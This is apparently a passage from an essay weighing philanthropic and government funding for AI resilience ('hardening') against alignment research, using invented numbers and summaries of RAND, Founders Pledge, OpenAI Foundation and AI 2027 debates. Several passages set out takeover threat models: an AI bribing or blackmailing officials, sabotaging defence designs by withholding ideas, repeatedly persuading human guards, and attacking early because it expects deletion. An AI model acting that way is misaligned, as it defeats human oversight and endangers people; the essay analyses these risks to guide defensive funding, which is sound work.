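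*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, argues for resilience on the grounds of national advantage rather than safety. Jackson expects AI accidents to be common, and draws on Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices are. A country's net gain from AI therefore depends on how much it loses to accidents. For example, a country that leads in AI might gain $100 billion a year and lose $60 billion of it to accidents, for a net gain of $40 billion. A slower, better-prepared rival might gain $80 billion and lose $20 billion, for a net gain of $60 billion.

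Officials could take this as a reason to hold developers to safety rules or as a reason to pay them less attention. If a country can do well without being first, its government has less reason to exempt developers from safety rules for fear of losing a race. But Jackson writes that a durable strategy is "less about how models are developed" than about how people deploy them and what surrounds them. Critics of resilience fear this shift of attention away from developers. Officials who expect accidents whatever they do may also see less point in preventing them, although Jackson includes avoiding a race to the bottom on AI safety among his five areas of competition.

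In these cases, no officials gave up a bill or budget line on model safety in return for a resilience measure. The British government announced its new biosecurity laboratory and a larger budget for the AI Security Institute in the same package. But a handful of examples can't rule out a trade elsewhere, and many trades would leave no public record. A trade would be easy to spot if a committee replaced a testing requirement in a bill with a resilience programme, or if a minister cited a new laboratory as the reason for rejecting rules on developers. It would be much harder to detect if nobody drafted the testing requirement because the staff who would have written it were working on biosecurity. Researchers could look for such cases by asking legislative staff which AI proposals they had dropped and what they had worked on instead.

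## Why funders disagree about the next dollar

Funders who have read the same budgets can still disagree about where the next dollar should go, because budgets don't show how much good it would do. In the inequality from the section on opportunity cost, that good is *h* if the dollar goes to hardening, *m* if it goes to alignment, and *o* if it goes to whatever else the funder would have paid for. Each funder has to estimate these values by judging how neglected the two fields are, how readily money turns into progress, and what one field is worth if the other fails. Some critics also think funders' judgements follow their financial interests.

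### Neglected compared with what

Founders Pledge calls resilience "a relatively neglected area within philanthropy", so a new donor should be able to do more good there. Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation points out that AI companies already put substantial resources into model safety. The early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers "only one part of the puzzle". He still wants organisations outside the companies to do more alignment research.

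But philanthropists aren't the only people who pay for resilience. A bank will protect its own network whether or not a foundation helps, and health ministries were watching for outbreaks long before AI. Fewer organisations have a reason to pay for independent alignment research. If a university group finds a flaw in an oversight method that every AI company uses, all the companies benefit and none has to pay. Zaremba accepts part of this reply. He notes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cyber defence, and expects the Foundation to concentrate on organisations that can't.

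The reply is more convincing for banks than for pathogen networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that each organisation has a reason to spend too little on resilience because the benefits are spread across so many people. A network that gives fifty countries an early warning has much the same trouble finding customers as the university group.

Where the next dollar should go also depends on whose money the funder counts. The table below assumes the logarithmic returns from the 75/25 example, with three times as much weight on alignment as on hardening. Hardening is then the more neglected field whenever it has less than a third as much money as alignment.

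| Money counted | Alignment | Hardening | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 budgets, with the whole AI portfolio as alignment | $351m | $65m | Hardening (1.8 times as much) |
| The same budgets, with half the AI portfolio as alignment | $176m | $65m | Alignment (1.1 times) |
| First row plus Britain's October 2026 hardening money | $351m | $460m | Alignment (3.9 times) |
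| Third row plus $1.5bn of research inside AI companies | $1,851m | $460m | Hardening (1.3 times) |

The $1.5 billion is invented, and the British money probably covers several years, so the exact ratios mean little. But each field leads in two of the four rows. Founders Pledge's claim is only about philanthropy, the first two rows, and whether it holds there depends on how much of Coefficient's AI portfolio pays for alignment.

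A funder adding up the spending in a field should count only the money that does the same job as its own grant. Research inside an AI company counts if the company publishes it and other developers can use it, but not if it only makes one chatbot more polite. Likewise, a hospital's ordinary antivirus budget counts only if the software would help against an AI-assisted attack.

Some people compare their field with the AI industry instead. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* argues for more alignment funding partly on the grounds that spending on AI capabilities is 1,000 times greater. That ratio is hard to confirm. Fox put alignment spending below $400 million a year, and the Safety Report counts $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024, which gives a ratio of about 85 to 1. The investment figure leaves out what large companies spend from their own revenue, so the true ratio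 could be much higher. The Safety Report makes the same comparison for resilience, setting items such as £4 million of British grants against the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. These comparisons may be a reason to spend more on both fields, but they don't help a funder choose between them.

Alignment research can also look crowded compared with work on other dangers from AI. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) suggests that an extra person may now achieve less in alignment because more people work on it. In a reply, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that people in effective altruism and AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into stopping a small group from seizing power with AI.

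A crowded field can still deserve a high priority. At a meeting in February 2026, MacAskill asked 16 people how they would rank causes if they had one very capable person to assign. They ranked the concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. The sample was tiny and possibly unrepresentative, and the question was about assigning a person rather than spending a dollar.

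### Whether resilience is easier

Founders Pledge also expects the same effort to produce more progress on resilience than on prevention. It gives two reasons. First, companies and states are racing to build more capable AI, which makes it increasingly hard to stop somebody from deploying a dangerous system. Second, prevention requires deep technical knowledge of AI, while resilience can build on existing crisis management. For example, a hospital that has practised for ransomware already has backups and staff who know how to work on paper.

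However, a familiar measure won't necessarily work against AI. The Safety Report describes current AI resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber-attacks are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Most of the report's examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce damage and speed up recovery, which is some reason to expect them to help against AI too.

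How well a measure keeps working as AI advances probably depends on what AI changes. An offline backup restores a hospital's records whether a person or an AI system encrypted them. A course that teaches people to spot badly drawn hands in fake photographs stops working once image models draw hands well. The Singapore Consensus adds that preparing for incidents nobody can foresee is difficult. It also argues that dealing with the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model will help defenders prepare for the next generation of attacks, so some of the benefit may come from practice.

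Protecting only part of a system can help less than funders expect, even when each measure works. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Some measures could also backfire, since AI tools built for defenders may help attackers too. The Safety Report cites a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

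To support his case, Zaremba points out that cities learned to live with fire by building hydrant networks and setting up fire departments, and that electricity became safe enough for a child to flip a switch. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath. But his examples of electrical safety include insulated wires and breakers, which make the electrical system itself safer. Under the sorting rule, their equivalents for AI would mostly be alignment and control research. Hydrants are a better analogy for hardening, although a human attacker or a misaligned AI system, unlike fire, might seek out the places that lack protection.

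Alignment research has no better proof that it will succeed than resilience work does. *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment* argues that this uncertainty is no reason to spend little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment money reduces risk about as well as military spending does, and a 50% chance that it is useless. On average, it would be half as effective as military spending, which can't justify spending thousands of times less on it. The argument depends on the 50% figure, which nobody has measured. It also applies equally well to untested resilience measures, so it gives funders a better reason to support both fields than to choose one over the other.

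Testing could settle some of this disagreement. Suppose a $10 million hardening programme has a 50% chance of doing 1 unit of good per dollar and a 50% chance of doing nothing, while alignment research reliably does 0.6 units per dollar. Alignment looks better, because it produces 6 million units against an expected 5 million. But if a $1 million trial could show whether the programme works, the funder could spend the other $9 million on the better option. That would produce 9 million units if the programme works and 5.4 million if it doesn't, an average of 7.2 million. So even a funder who currently prefers alignment may have good reason to pay for hardening trials. Trials would still leave some questions open, since a mock outbreak can show how soon a detector raises the alarm but not whether a government would act on the alarm in a real outbreak.

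### What each buys if the other fails

Funders disagree most deeply about what happens if alignment fails. Founders Pledge defines the "takeover threshold" as the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity, and describes resilience as work that raises that threshold. It suggests closing gaps in defences against pandemics and nuclear war, keeping advanced AI out of nuclear weapons control, and training key officials to resist bribery and blackmail by an AI system.

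Raising the threshold of capability that an AI system needs to take over gives people more time. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100, and the best systems score 50 now and double their score every year. They would reach the threshold in one year. If hardening raised it to 200, they would need two. If capability doubled every month instead, the same hardening would add only a month. The extra time is most useful if somebody uses it to align the next system or to notice that the current one is dangerous, so the value of a higher threshold depends partly on alignment research.

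One view is that no realistic threshold would hold. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI leads by 2030 to something like utopia or to the end of humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes and answers several of Buterin's arguments.

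Buterin wants defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than hunt down attackers. He doubts that a biological weapon would wipe out humanity as cleanly as the AI 2027 scenario describes. If the strongest AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI close behind the leader could probably do this in time, but he doesn't expect one to exist. The leading company may already have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business, and even a six-month lead might be too much to overcome. He thinks companies that take the time to align their systems properly would fall more than three months behind.

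The AI researcher Abram Demski adds that in the scenario all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, and people would depend on those systems to design their defences. The systems could fail to produce the important defences, or produce bad versions of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to build superintelligence, doubts that people prepare early enough. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

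Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, is more hopeful. He points out that factories and defences take years to build, so being six months behind may not be fatal. Staff at an AI company could also check for sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo replies that a few suspicious employees wouldn't persuade the rest, since a dangerous AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden thinks the check would have a substantial effect if the whole company took it seriously.

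Much of this dispute is about timing. A misaligned system in 2029 could sabotage the design of a new air filter, but it would have more trouble sabotaging a filter with no software that a school installed in 2027. Kokotajlo accepts that there is more time to build and deploy defences if dangerous AI arrives later. His objection therefore applies most strongly to funders who expect superintelligence within a few years, and to defences that nobody has started building.

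In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that a superintelligence would still face the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and they reject the assumption that it would be all but omnipotent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is sympathetic to their aim but critical of their safeguards. For example, Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend disconnecting computers from the internet, but the Stuxnet computer worm got past that precaution without a superintelligence being involved.

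The commentary is more favorable to their idea of requiring several people to approve access to a critical system. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each guard. Five guards who decide independently cut its chance of success to about 3%. But if it can try 100 times, it has a 96% chance of getting through at least once. With ten guards and the same number of attempts, that chance falls to about 9%. So a chain of guards can work, provided it is long, the number of attempts is limited and no single argument or threat persuades everyone. Doing this for every weapon, water supply and power station would be much harder.

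Hardening may be more useful against weaker systems. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI might attack before it was likely to win. It might expect developers to delete it and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might want something short of world domination, or overestimate its own abilities. In each case, ordinary defences could decide the outcome.

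Hardening also protects against people who misuse AI. Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove its safeguards, however well the developer aligned it, and an AI that obeys its user is dangerous if that user is a terrorist. A defence that stops the attack works whether a person or an AI is behind it. The commentary on the RAND paper presents this as the main advantage of hardening the world.

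These views lead to different predictions about what hardening is worth. The next two tables use invented odds that humanity survives. In the first table, hardening is mainly a backup in case alignment fails.

| | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 95% | 97% |
| Alignment fails | 20% | 40% |

In the second, a misaligned system defeats every defence, but misuse remains a serious danger even after alignment succeeds.

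| | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment fails | 5% | 5% |

Someone who gives alignment a 20% chance of success would expect hardening to raise the chance of survival by 16.4 percentage points in the first case, but only 3 in the second. With an 80% chance of success, the gain is 5.6 points in the first case and 12 in the second. So pessimism about alignment is a reason to fund hardening only if the defences would work against a misaligned system. If they wouldn't, optimists should want more hardening than pessimists do, and Hutchinson's observation that alignment looks more promising than some people expected would be a reason to fund hardening.

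Hardening also changes the value of alignment research. Without hardening, raising the chance of alignment by ten percentage points adds 7.5 points to the chance of survival in both cases. With hardening, it adds 5.7 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Hardening makes alignment research less valuable in the first case, which makes the two substitutes in economists' terms, and more valuable in the second, which makes them complements. Real programmes are probably a mixture of substitute and complement, since a pathogen detector, for example, could help against both a terrorist and a misaligned AI, though perhaps less against the AI.

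### Money tied to AI companies

Critics suspect that some funders favour resilience because it costs AI companies nothing. The obvious target is the OpenAI Foundation, a major shareholder in OpenAI whose board largely overlaps with the company's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that more than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants charitable assets to serve the public. Judith Bell, chief impact officer at the San Francisco Foundation, said the arrangement "does not speak to independent decision-making".

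This complaint is about governance and would apply to any programme the Foundation ran. Heath comes closer to criticising resilience itself. He takes Zaremba's use of the word as a sign that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something for society to withstand.

The Foundation has a financial incentive to pay for things like a hospital's backups, which don't put its holdings at risk the way a new safety law could. It holds about $167 billion, mostly in OpenAI shares, so a law that reduced the company's value by 1% could lose the Foundation up to $1.7 billion on paper, about 13 times the resilience grants it announced in June 2026.

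But this incentive doesn't clearly favour hardening over alignment. OpenAI can sell a model more easily if it reliably does what customers ask, so alignment research may be good for the share price too. The Foundation has more to lose from campaigns for binding rules, and from evaluations that show a model is unsafe just before its release. If the critics are right, governance work and independent testing are more likely to lose funding than alignment research as a whole.

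The funders have answers. Zaremba calls alignment "critical" and central to the Foundation's work. The OpenAI Foundation says it will support independent testing and stronger industry standards, both of which could restrain OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs independent groups with different approaches. OpenAI gave its British alignment money through the AI Security Institute, which already had a grantmaking process and a pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Letting a government body run the selection is better evidence of independence than a statement of principle.

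The Foundation's own promises are harder to check without a full list of its resilience grantees. Once a list is published, outsiders can look for groups whose findings or proposals would cost OpenAI money. Grants to many evaluators and standards bodies would weaken the charge. It would be stronger if the programme funded only air filters and software patches, even if all of them were worth buying.

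The conflict of interest may be a reason for company-linked funders to choose hardening. The Foundation could pay for a pathogen detector, which doesn't involve judging OpenAI's models, and leave evaluations of those models to donors with no stake in AI. This works only if those donors have enough money and separate organisations run the detector and the evaluations. A non-profit that ran the detector with the Foundation's money and also tested OpenAI's models would still have a reason to judge them leniently.

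Funders can also make different choices without contradicting each other, because they have different jobs. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Zaremba told Heath that even if OpenAI made the safest models available, that wouldn't solve the problem of disappearing jobs. This mission gives the foundation reasons to fund work other than alignment that a foundation set up to prevent human extinction wouldn't have. A health ministry may have no authority to fund alignment at all, whatever its officials believe.

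### The case for advocacy

A third group would give the next dollar to neither field. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) discusses misuse, mass unemployment, the possible mistreatment of AI systems and other dangers that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He thinks that if AI transforms the world within ten years, research won't solve these problems in time and the best answer is to pause the most advanced AI development.

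Part of Dickens's argument is that getting even one of the problems wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. A pause would give people more time to work on every problem. He also notes that AI companies are at least working on alignment, while they mostly ignore the other problems.

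The case for advocacy is stronger if alignment research will soon have more money than it can use, as the forecasts of Anthropic donations suggest. An extra dollar would then do little for researchers, but could still pay for a campaign. This argument is weaker if the donations don't arrive, because research may then need the dollar. Dickens argues instead from a shortage of time, so his argument would hold even if research were short of money too.

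Dickens has doubts about his own answer, because a worldwide pause would be hard to achieve and a partial one might be worse than none. He is also unsure that people would use the time well, since most don't care much about topics like the welfare of AI systems. One reader who wants a global pause replied that they had no idea how they personally could bring one about, but could at least see how to do useful research on inequality. Another agreed that the field has many researchers and too few people doing other things, but suspected that many of those other things wouldn't help either.

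*If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment* gives a different reply, that if more time can help alignment, so can more money. This is only partly convincing, because money and time aren't interchangeable. Doubling a budget won't produce experienced researchers next month, while a two-year pause would give a training programme time to produce some. A pause would also give engineers time to build detectors and secure hospitals, so supporters of hardening might want one too. But a donor can't buy a pause directly. They can only fund a campaign for one, which has some chance of success, perhaps a small one, while a grant to a research group at least pays for research. Advocates of a pause also have to consider whether resilience programmes would reduce the political pressure for one.

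### Three sets of beliefs

The inequality shows which of these disagreements would change a funding decision. Hardening is worth funding if *h* is greater than *a*·*m* + (1 − *a*)·*o*, where *a* is the displacement share. The table uses *a* = 0.3 throughout, so 30 cents of each hardening dollar would otherwise have gone to alignment. The beliefs in the table are roughly those of Founders Pledge, Kokotajlo and Dickens, but the numbers are invented, and none of the three has endorsed them.

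| Belief | *h* | *m* | *o* | Value given up per dollar | Gain or loss from hardening | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience is a neglected and useful backup | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | +0.43 | *a* above about 0.78 |
| A misaligned superintelligence would defeat any defence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 | *h* above 0.37 |
| Research won't be ready in time, so advocacy comes first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.25 | *o* below about 0.54 |

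Someone with the first set of beliefs has reason to find out where the money comes from, because hardening passes at a displacement share of 0.3 but fails at 0.8. A foundation with separate programmes could therefore reasonably fund it, while a single fund for AI and biosecurity might not.

Someone with the second set would learn little from better data on budgets. Even if hardening took nothing from alignment, it would only match the funder's other options, and it would beat them only if it brought in money for alignment. This person needs evidence about *h*, such as evidence on whether dangerous systems will arrive gradually and whether people will misuse AI before a superintelligence exists.

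In the third row, the displacement share has the opposite effect. This person values advocacy above alignment, so hardening looks better when more of its money comes out of alignment. Hardening passes if the share is above 0.8, because little of the money would otherwise have gone to advocacy.

The 0.9 in that row also applies only if the funder would otherwise have paid for advocacy. If a foundation will never fund campaigns and would otherwise spend the money on something worth 0.1, the value given up falls from 0.75 to 0.19 and hardening passes easily. Someone who thinks advocacy is the best use of money could therefore oppose a hardening grant from a donor who funds campaigns but welcome the same grant from one who doesn't.
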